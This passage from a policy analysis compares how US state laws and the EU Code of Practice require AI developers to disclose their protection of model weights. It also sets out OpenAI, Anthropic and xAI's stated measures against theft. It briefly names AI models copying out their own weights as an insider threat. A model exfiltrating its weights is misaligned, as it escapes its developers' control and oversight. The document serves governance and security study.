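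Neither state sets a standard for the justification a company must give when it changes its published security practices. "Our competitors have not reached this level either" would be enough. No official has to approve the change, and neither act prevents the company from training or releasing a model in the meantime. But an outsider would have both versions and the company's reason for the change. Together these are better evidence about the attacker the company defends against than anything else the acts require. Neither act requires the company to keep the old version online, so outsiders who want to compare the two need to save their own copies.

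The rule works only if the company named a target. A framework that mentions "sophisticated threats" can stay the same while the defences get weaker. The company must still comply with its framework, so it would have to amend the document or be in breach if it dropped a measure described there, but it could drop any other measure without notice. The duty also applies only to a "material" modification, a term that neither act defines, so a company could make several small changes and argue that none was material.

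Both states also require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer has to update the document only "as appropriate" and need not publish what the review found. An unchanged security section might therefore mean that the company checked its defences and found them adequate, or that its review was cursory.

### Security in the transparency report

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For all frontier developers, the report covers basic facts unrelated to security, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework for that model.

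This last item could cover security measures. The framework has to address the protection of weights, so measures that protect this model's weights are steps taken to fulfil it. A developer might report, for example, that the new model reached a capability threshold in its framework and that the developer moved the weights to a more restricted system before launch. Such a statement would be more useful than the framework's general description because it concerns one model at one date.

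But the developer can also leave security out of the report. The acts require a summary of other steps without listing them, and a company that describes only how it stops customers from misusing the model has still summarised some. The omission would be easier to challenge if the company's framework required stronger security for that kind of model, because the report would then leave out a step the framework required.

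The report describes the role of outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risk. These assessments usually test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so the evaluators may never have tried to steal the weights. The framework must separately cover the use of third parties to judge how well the developer's measures against catastrophic risk work. Weight security could count as one of those measures, so the developer can choose to describe security testing there, but neither act requires it to publish the result.

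The transparency report also comes too late for some of the most valuable weights, because it is due only when a company deploys a model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could train a powerful model, use it for its own research for a year and never deploy it. A thief might want that model more than any product on sale, but the public would have only the company's general framework, with no transparency report on how the company protected that model.

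### The clause that New York dropped

An earlier print of New York's RAISE bill, Senate bill S6953-A, had a more demanding clause. It required the developer to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that, if carried out successfully, would reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". The legislature passed a later print, S6953-B. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, lists the same three kinds of protection but not the phrase about sophisticated actors.

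| | First New York bill (S6953-A) | California SB 53 | New York's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | "Reasonable" protections that appropriately reduce the risk | How it "approaches" its practices | "In detail" how it "handles" its practices |
| What it protects | Frontier models within its control | Unreleased model weights | Unreleased model weights |
| Against what | Unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm | Unauthorised modification or transfer | Unauthorised modification or transfer |
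| By whom | Anyone, including "sophisticated actors" | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties |
| Can others check compliance? | The protocol must let a third party tell | No such requirement | No such requirement |

The word "reasonable" in the first bill set a minimum, though a vague one, so a developer whose honest description revealed poor security would have failed the requirement. Under the 2026 act, a developer with poor security complies if it describes that security accurately and in enough detail, unless its framework promises something better. The first bill also referred to sophisticated actors, which gave readers a type of attacker to measure the description against. It didn't specify whether that meant a criminal syndicate or a foreign intelligence service, which are far apart on RAND's scale, but a developer could not have complied by discussing only unsophisticated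 attackers such as password thieves.

The loss of a different clause matters more to outsiders. The first bill required developers to state their protocol's requirements specifically enough for the company or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them, and the act as signed had a similar requirement, according to Mondaq's summary. "No more than 50 employees can copy the complete weights" would have met this standard, but "We restrict access appropriately" would not, since nobody can check it. If the clause had survived, much of the vagueness that the present wording allows would have been unlawful in New York.

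Hochul gave her reasons in a memorandum when she signed the first act. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm DWT. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes another passage, in which she said that the legislature had agreed to require frameworks with "standardized criteria". Her office also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to a press release on EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

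Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. Lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year, and she signed them on 27 March 2026.

Her objection about specificity has some force, because a developer reading the first bill could not know in advance which protections a court would find reasonable, or how far they had to reduce the risk. But courts routinely apply reasonableness standards in negligence cases, and lawmakers could have kept the clause and told DFS to define it. The replacement removed the vague standard instead. The replacement's "standardized criteria" are the ten subjects, which give every framework similar headings but do not make the text beneath them comparable.

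The 2026 act improved on S6953-A in some respects. S6953-A required "detail" in the description of testing but not of cybersecurity, while the 2026 act requires it for every subject. The 2026 act also explicitly mentions insiders, and it requires a company that weakens its framework to justify the change. Under S6953-A, a company only had to publish the new version.

### What DFS can add

The New York office can write general rules about these duties, but DWT notes that California's act gives Cal OES no comparable power. If California's clause proves too weak, the legislature will probably have to amend it, because the state Department of Technology's annual review concerns which models and companies the law covers.

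New York's rulemaking power comes from two sentences in section 1429, at the end of the 2026 act. The first authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This seems enough to let the office define "in detail", and the definition could require every framework to state the class of attacker the developer is preparing for. The office could also settle whether the weights of a model on sale count as unreleased.

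The second sentence goes further but uses a weaker verb. The office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as more information after an incident or a duty to send frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to report their security staff or budget would depend on this sentence, and a company could argue that the power to consider a requirement is not the power to impose one. That argument looks weak, because it would leave the sentence with almost no purpose, but it could delay a rule in court. A rule requiring developers to reach SL4 would have a much weaker legal basis, because the act concerns disclosure.

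The office might also be able to get security information through the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file before they operate in New York. The office decides the form of the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The act lists names, addresses, contacts and owners. The office's power to add questions on security could be disputed, because a developer would argue that the list shows what kind of information the legislature had in mind.

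Even the existing list has one item relevant to state-backed attackers. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. RAND includes investor vetting at SL4, since a foreign government might use a shareholding to get at a company's secrets. The office's public list of filers must leave out their contact details, but the act does not make clear whether it may name their owners. For a company with a publicly traded parent, the threshold is 50 percent, so the disclosure will seldom reveal anything new.

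In September 2026, Hochul announced Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act and the first full-time employee of the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would follow. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul also raised the possibility of further safeguards, such as a "kill switch".

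DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and DFS had issued guidance on filing by the start of December. The National Law Review's guide covers the registration deadline of 1 January 2027, the timing of incident reports and a 30-day limit for filings after each quarter, but it mentions no rule on what a framework must contain about security. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

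A new state research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If so, its experts will read the same general description of weight security as everyone else. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* refers to frameworks that companies "submitted", but the act requires only that they publish these on their websites.

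### The bank rule as a model

DFS also wrote and enforces 23 NYCRR Part 500, a cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers with duties whose fulfilment someone can check. A bank must have specialists try to break into its systems at least once a year, use multifactor login, and notify DFS of certain incidents within 72 hours. Every April, its highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign a filing in which they either certify that the bank materially complied during the previous year or identify the sections it did not comply with and say when it will fix the problem.

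Each of these duties gives DFS something definite to check. It can ask when the last penetration test was done and by whom, and an executive who signs a false certificate takes a personal risk. The annual admission of what is missing resembles the control gap because it compares the company's actual measures with a fixed list.

Part 500 would need changes before it could work for model weights. It covers financial companies' systems and customer information, and doesn't specify what kind of attacker a bank must withstand. RAND's scale puts multifactor login at SL1 and outside security reviews at SL2, so an AI developer could meet similar requirements and still be far from SL4. Banks also send their filings to DFS, and the public doesn't see which sections a bank has failed to meet.

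A rule for AI developers could use the same form with different questions. Each year the developer could state how many people can copy the complete weights, whether any copies sit outside its main storage, and which class of attacker it is preparing for. It could also state when an outside team last tried to take the weights, how many weeks the team had, and whether it succeeded. Two senior executives would sign the answers. The developer could publish the attacker class and the test date, and send the rest to DIGIT in confidence.

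DFS would have to decide how much of this it could base on section 1429. Questions about practices that protect unreleased weights would have the strongest basis, because they would implement an existing duty. Questions about spending or research secrets would depend on the weaker second sentence. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its July wording on new state obligations, New York's act might survive, but a security rule that DFS adopted afterwards would probably count as a new obligation.

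## What developers have published about their security

California's SB 53 lets companies decide how much to write about protecting their model weights, so readers can see what the law produces from the documents companies publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers publish policies for the most severe risks of their models, and the first policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also written documents specifically for SB 53, so readers can compare what these three publish under the law with what they publish by choice.

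### Legal documents and voluntary ones

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, released on 19 December 2025, covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, as well as how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic's compliance portal showed the text in a viewer that made it hard to download or copy, which hinders outsiders who need to save old versions.

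Anthropic also kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. The company uses the compliance framework to address SB 53 and other regulation, and the older policy to set out its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to the compliance documents.

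Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code, while its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. xAI uses one document for both SB 53 and the EU Code.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework but not with a separate voluntary policy. A company can therefore limit what outsiders can hold it to by putting its cautious commitments in the framework and its ambitious ones in the policy. The act's ban on misleading statements applies to both documents where they concern catastrophic risk. It would cover a false claim that two people currently approve every export of model weights, but probably not a sincere plan for next year that the company later drops.

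### The attackers that companies name

OpenAI does not name a class of attacker in its framework. It aims to protect weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", and it lists measures against insiders. Someone trying to place the company on RAND's scale could not tell from the framework whether its security measures are meant to stop a criminal gang, an intelligence service or only a careless employee.

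xAI (2026) names almost everyone. In its framework of 30 June, it promises to keep a written Security Goal naming the attackers that its measures are "designed to protect against". They include skilled non-state groups, insiders, state-backed attackers and any others that xAI can foresee. This list tells readers that xAI has state-backed attackers in mind. But RAND has two classes of state-backed operation, OC4 and OC5, and xAI's wording covers both. "Designed to protect against" is also a claim about purpose, so it could be true of a measure that fails.

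Anthropic has been the most explicit of the three about attackers it did not plan to stop. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used AI Safety Levels, the company's own scale, which does not correspond to RAND's despite the similar name. Models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons needed the third level, ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, as well as state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

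That reason is strongest for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a chatbot's advice. It doesn't cover other motives for stealing a model, such as saving years of research. The exclusion may have been reasonable for the risk Anthropic was assessing, but it doesn't imply that intelligence services have no interest in the weights.

Anthropic's standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them (Anthropic 2026, change log). Although the company called this a minor revision, it mattered because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, in the same month. RAND expects defences against disgruntled employees at SL3 and above.

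It was also unclear who counted as an insider. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in their data centres, and their engineers may work on systems that process the weights. If "insider" meant only Anthropic's own staff, the company promised protection against a skilled, dishonest engineer at a cloud company but not against one of its own. If it included cloud staff, the standard excluded many more potential attackers than a reader might suppose.

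The 2026 policy drops the safety levels as its main structure and sets out both what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in creating novel biological or chemical weapons, and it recommends the same for models that automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the first kind of model and ambitious security research projects for the second. It writes that it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations, because a developer that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe.

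Neither recommendation applies until a model crosses the relevant threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of its threshold for automated research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. If a later model crosses the threshold, the difference between the two columns will be the closest thing to a published security gap, because the company will have stated both the protection it believes necessary and the lesser protection it has promised. The columns still won't show the company's actual protection, which could be better or worse than promised.

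Anthropic's policy also makes its recommended security level depend on whether potential attackers are bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Under the policy, developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by one. Those who are bound would not have to count as threats to each other's weights. A state could sign an agreement and keep spying, so outsiders have reason to be wary of a lower target justified this way.

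### Measures: encryption, access and fake weights

OpenAI groups its measures under four headings: protection of unreleased weights, interfaces to those weights, insider threats and security assurance. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and requires approval from more than one person for access. It screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may use measures that the list leaves out.

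The developers give no figures for these measures. For example, OpenAI limits the rate at which authorised staff can access the weights through an interface, but does not publish the limit. Its description would be accurate for a limit of a few kilobytes a second, at which stealing a terabyte would take years, or for one of 10 gigabytes a second, at which it would take less than two minutes.

Anthropic published a much more specific list, with 17 groups of measures, in October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. The change log preserves it as a non-binding description of planned ASL-3 security, and the company said many parts were already in place. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that give them no direct access to the weights. Staff computers would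 run only approved software, and specialists would search offices for hidden microphones and similar devices.

The list even includes honeypots, including fake model weights, which alert the security team when someone accesses them. Disclosing this may do Anthropic little harm, because an intruder who knows that some copies are fake still has to find out which ones, and each attempt risks setting off an alarm. OpenAI or xAI could publish a similarly detailed list without showing attackers how their networks are laid out.

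Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described some of the company's measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers. These included two-person approval, control over staff software, and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND includes a similar limit at SL4, but one enforced by hardware. An intruder with enough privileges may be able to raise or switch off a limit that exists only in software.

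xAI lists encryption of model weights, access according to an employee's role and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfer. These are sensible measures for any company with a valuable file. On their own they do not show whether one employee could copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

All three companies have also described measures that concern customers' use of models rather than the theft of weights. xAI, for instance, tries to stop customers from collecting its models' written reasoning on a large scale to train a competing model. A company could do this and still keep its weights on a badly protected server, though the neighbouring sentences about encryption can make the measure look like weight security.

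### What the certificates and outside reviews cover

OpenAI and xAI cite well-known standards to support their security claims. These standards give outsiders some assurance because a separate firm usually examines the company. But each is too narrow to show whether a state-backed attacker could steal the weights.

OpenAI aligns its security programme with four standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 27001 requires an organisation to identify its information security risks, choose controls and review them. ISO 27017 adds guidance for cloud services. ISO 27018 and ISO 27701 concern personal data and privacy, so they matter mainly to customers. OpenAI is certified under ISO 27001, but such a certificate covers only the systems the company chose to include, and OpenAI does not state in the framework whether these include the machines on which it trains unreleased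 models.

SOC 2 Type II, which both companies cite, is an accounting firm's examination of whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The company describes its controls, and the examiner tests them against general criteria. If a developer says its managers review access every quarter, the examiner checks whether they did, but doesn't have to judge how many people should have access. The full reports usually go to customers under confidentiality agreements, so the public sees only that a report exists.

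xAI adopted its security standards "based on" NIST SP 800-171, a set of US government requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. That wording doesn't claim that xAI meets every requirement. NIST also wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for information that advanced, persistent attackers are likely to target, and xAI does not cite it. Yet xAI mentions such attackers elsewhere in the same framework, where it warns that they might use its models to speed up their own operations.

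OpenAI also lists red teaming, in which specialists imitate real attackers, and penetration testing. It places both among its "internal and external assessments", so a reader can't tell whether the testers worked for OpenAI. It gives no dates, durations or results. Anthropic's 2024 plan specified outside testers, a range of specialists who would simulate attacks through insiders and software suppliers, but it also reported no results.

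Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR as organisations that have tested its models, but these testers examine what a model can do, not how well the company guards its weights. The 2026 policy requires at least one expert and disinterested outside party to review Anthropic's Risk Reports on its most capable models. These periodic reports explain how the models' capabilities, the threats and the company's protections fit together. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, has approved the choice of reviewers since April 2026. Reviewers can challenge a weak argument about security, but reviewing a report does not test whether someone could steal the weights.

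### Money, staff and the five indicators compared

OpenAI writes that it takes a "risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", but gives no budget or headcount. xAI gives neither in its security passage. Anthropic's 2024 plan lists the skills its security team should have, including defence against sophisticated persistent attackers, but not the team's size. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to fund "moonshot" research on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not say how much it will spend.

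The table sets the three companies' texts against the five indicators, with any claimed security level and explicit exclusions added.

| | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic, voluntary policy and ASL-3 texts | xAI, framework of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and staff | No figures | Skills of the security team, without its size; no sum for research projects | No figures |
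| Attacker defended against | None named, apart from insiders | Non-state attackers under ASL-3; state-backed attackers in the industry recommendations | Sophisticated non-state, insider, state-sponsored and "other foreseeable" actors |
| Level claimed | None | ASL-3, its own scale; recommends RAND SL4 for the industry above certain thresholds | None |
| Measures in place | Four groups, without quantities | 17 groups planned in 2024; later account of ASL-3 measures | Encryption, role-based access, monitoring |
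| Outside tests | ISO 27001, SOC 2, internal and external assessments; no results | Outside attack teams in the 2024 plan; outside review of Risk Reports | SOC 2; no results |
| Breaches and near misses | Response process only | None in the 2024 plan | Response process only |
| Explicit exclusions | None | In 2025: state programmes targeting the company, about ten strong non-state groups, sophisticated insiders | None |

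A company that never names the limits of its security has nothing to list in the last row, so the row does not show that OpenAI and xAI defend against more attackers than Anthropic did in 2025. Anthropic's exclusions make it look worse in a careless comparison, but they gave outsiders more information about the gap than any other statement in the table. If journalists or regulators punish such admissions, companies will have another reason to leave them out.

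### Before and after SB 53

xAI's text offers the cleanest comparison, because the company published similar passages before the law took effect, just as it did so, and six months later. In the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) claimed that its security was good enough to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It gave no measures to support the claim, apart from its general reference to limiting the collection of its models' reasoning.

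On 30 December 2025, two days before the California duty began, xAI issued a new version that declared compliance with SB 53. It repeated the claim, and the passage's only new information about weight security was a 16-word sentence listing encryption, role-based access and monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer". That phrase echoes the act's wording.

xAI made larger changes in the June 2026 version. It added insiders and state-sponsored actors to the attackers it names, promised to document a Security Goal and review it yearly, and added references to NIST and SOC 2. "Security Goal" is a term from the EU Code, which the framework cites several times, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin about a month later. The Code is therefore a better explanation for the added attackers than SB 53, which doesn't require developers to name any.

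At the same time, xAI removed the claim that its security would stop a motivated non-state thief. That claim was vague, but a theft by a criminal gang could have proved it wrong. The new text refers to "appropriate" standards, which such a theft would not clearly contradict. The company's lawyers may not have wanted to defend the old claim once a misleading statement could bring a penalty, or the drafters may have rewritten the passage to match the Code. The edit is consistent with the worry that legal duties push companies towards weaker promises, but one company's edit cannot establish a pattern. If the deletion was a material modification, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days.

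OpenAI and Anthropic describe their compliance frameworks as largely based on their existing practices. OpenAI said its framework applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. Anthropic wrote that much of its framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

Anthropic defends the law on different grounds, arguing that making existing practices mandatory prevents developers from quietly abandoning them when competition intensifies. This is fair as far as it goes, since a repackaged promise is worth more if breaking it carries a penalty. But the law protects only the commitments a company includes in its SB 53 framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its commitment to bring its own models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It openly announced and explained the change,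 but the act's rule on justifying modifications did not clearly require this, because the policy was separate from the framework.

The rewritten policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a public list of goals for security and other areas. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its own progress publicly. One early goal was to launch the moonshot security projects. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

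Launching a research project helps show whether a developer has started the slow work that SL5 would require, even though it doesn't immediately make any weights safer. An outsider can also check the roadmap again in a year to see whether Anthropic has dropped or postponed any goals.

### What a new model's release adds

The system card a company publishes with a new model, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, could include how the company protects the model's weights. Anthropic's short description of its system cards lists capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments, but not weight security. Its May 2025 account of ASL-3 protections shows how a company can add this information, since it describes the security measures for a particular release and Anthropic's reason for adopting them.

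OpenAI writes in its framework that it documents risk assessments and mitigations in a model report and publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. The framework covers weight security in a separate chapter from those mitigations, so a system card could follow the framework without mentioning who can copy the new model's weights.

OpenAI's rules for updating the model report also depend mainly on what a model can do. Every six months, the company will decide whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, but it will consider one unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Moving an unchanged model to a less protected data centre would therefore not require an update under this rule. A separate rule calls for an update when the grounds for accepting a model's risks have been materially undermined, and a serious loss of security ought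 to count. But the examples OpenAI gives for that rule are changes in capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents, so a decline in security is unlikely to produce a new report unless it leads to a serious incident.

Anthropic's Risk Reports may prove more useful here. The company promises to include updates on its ASL-3 protections, and the reports cover its models at the time of publication rather than only at launch. Anthropic may redact sensitive details, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. It could therefore withhold the name of a cloud partner, which an outsider would need to judge whether the partner's security matches Anthropic's.

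### Attempts to score the documents

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure proposed in the safety and security chapter of the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

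The study was meant to show where the draft had precedent in the industry, and it found some precedent for much of it. It did not rate legal compliance or judge whether companies' policies were good, so it can't be used to rank developers by security. For example, a sentence about role-based access and a sentence about approval by two people might both be relevant to the same measure on access, even though the second describes a stronger barrier.

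METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a reference text rather than a score, written as the framework of an imaginary developer. The November version marks which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. In the August version, the developer must reach RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) before developing a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours.

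A sentence like this gives an outsider a trigger and a level to check, and the security passages from OpenAI and xAI provide neither. But METR warns that the mitigations in its example may be insufficient for their risk tier, and that the November text is not what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements. A company could match the example closely and still need stronger protection against an intelligence service.

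For the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sent companies a questionnaire. The section on whistleblowing lets a company link to a public policy, explain why its policy is private, or decline to answer. Such questions can bring out facts that no law requires companies to publish. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, and a company might decline to answer because its practices are poor or only because its lawyers are cautious.

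RAND makes five main additions at SL3, and each company's text can be scored on whether it describes a measure matching each addition. The scores depend heavily on the wording.

| RAND's addition at SL3 | OpenAI | Anthropic (2024 plan) | xAI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights through software that hinders copying | Yes: restricted, rate-limited interfaces | Yes: tools without direct access to weights | Not described |
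| Approval by more than one person | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Programme against insider threats | Yes: screening, training, monitoring | Yes | Insiders named, no programme described |
| Attack exercises by an elite outside team | Partly: red teaming, testers not specified | Partly: outside teams, skill not specified | Not described |
| Two independent layers of defence | "Layered controls", no number | Not described | Not described |

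If each "yes" counts as one point and each "partly" as half a point, OpenAI and Anthropic both score 3.5 out of 5 and xAI scores zero. OpenAI and Anthropic tie even though Anthropic's list is far more detailed. The score also ignores that OpenAI describes current practice while Anthropic describes plans, some of them unfinished when it published the list. xAI might already use every measure in the table and have chosen not to mention them. If it already uses three of them, naming those three in its framework would raise its score from zero to three without making its weights any harder to steal.

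## The security commitments in the EU Code of Practice

In June 2026, xAI promised to write a Security Goal, a duty that comes from the EU Code. The American state laws let a developer describe its security without naming an attacker, but a signatory of the Code must name the attackers it means to withstand. It must also explain to a regulator how its measures would stop them, though most of that explanation is never made public.

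### Article 55 and the effect of a signature

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so a company can't tell from the statute alone whether it has done enough.

Independent experts wrote the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code (European Commission (2025)). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect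 less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory may also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the updated text, so a company that disliked stricter security rules in a later version could decline to sign it and show compliance with the Act some other way.

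Timing also limits what the AI Office can demand. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to it.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) had reported about 26 initial signatories a year earlier, and the Commission does not explain the lower number on its page. The total is a poor indicator of security because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

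Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. All three have published the weights of many of their models, so their absence matters mainly for models they keep closed and for open models in the months before release. In those cases, they have no duty to write a Security Goal and can choose how to argue that their protection is adequate under Article 55.

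### Which attackers the Security Goal must cover

The security rules are in Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under Measure 6.1, the company sets a Security Goal that specifies the "threat actors" its protections are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors", and the company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

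The glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have substantial infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target. This is very close to RAND's OC3 class, the criminal syndicates and industrial spies that SL3 should stop. The minimum does not cover a gang that spends €3 million on an operation.

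The definition of insiders is broader, covering senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights out. It has no upper limit on skill, so an engineer bribed by an intelligence service should count. A company that signs the Code could hardly exclude sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did from May 2025.

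Commitment 6 does not mention state-backed attackers and covers them, if at all, only as "other expected threat actors". A company could leave them out, arguing that it has no evidence that any government is interested in its weights, or that a government would gain little from them. Commitment 6 aims to keep systemic risks acceptable, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A theft that only erased the developer's lead over competitors would not count. Anthropic's 2025 argument that a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model's advice fits the second reason well.

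Both reasons weaken as models improve. The Code names large-scale cyberattacks among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and a government could use a stolen model with strong hacking skills to carry out one. The Code also requires companies to interpret the commitments in light of the commitments' aim of reducing systemic risk. The better reading is that developers of the most capable models must count intelligence services as expected attackers. But the word "expected" lets each company make the first judgment about which attackers to include, and by mid-October 2026 the Commission had published no finding that settled the question.

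### What the duty protects, and until when

Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access and unauthorised release as well as theft, so it applies when an intruder runs a model on the developer's own servers. The state-law clauses cover only modification and transfer, and may miss that case. The Code also leaves little doubt that a company must protect the weights of a model it sells access to. Appendix 4, which lists the measures, uses the word "unreleased", but the commitment requires protection until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

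Commitment 6 has one exemption, for models less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief has no reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download.

The exemption could be hard to apply because a model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. For example, a closed model might be worse than the best open model at mathematics and coding but better at planning laboratory work. Its overall score may be lower, but a thief interested in biological weapons would still want it. The Code does not specify how to compare such models. Reading "inferior" as inferior in every respect relevant to a systemic risk would solve the problem, though a company might prefer to average across capabilities.

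The exemption also covers more models whenever someone publishes a better open model. The Code could then suddenly stop requiring a company to protect an old model. A sensible company would keep protecting it, because the model's weights might still reveal how the company builds models or help an attacker find methods that work on its successors.

### The measures in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires companies to implement the protections their Security Goal calls for, and Appendix 4 lists those every signatory needs. Some are ordinary office security, such as multifactor login, email filtering, rules for removable drives and regular software updates. The others concern the model weights and the people around them.

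| Area | Main measures | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and use of weights | A register of every device and place that holds a copy; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; at least 256-bit encryption; decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing; guarded data centres | Where confidential computing is "appropriate" |
| Interfaces to the weights | Access only for the software and people that need it, with a check at least every six months; security review of the code; limits on how fast data can leave | The speed limit, and how many people may use less protected interfaces |
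| Insiders | Background checks; training; isolated environments for running models; checks for tampering with training data | How deep the background checks go |
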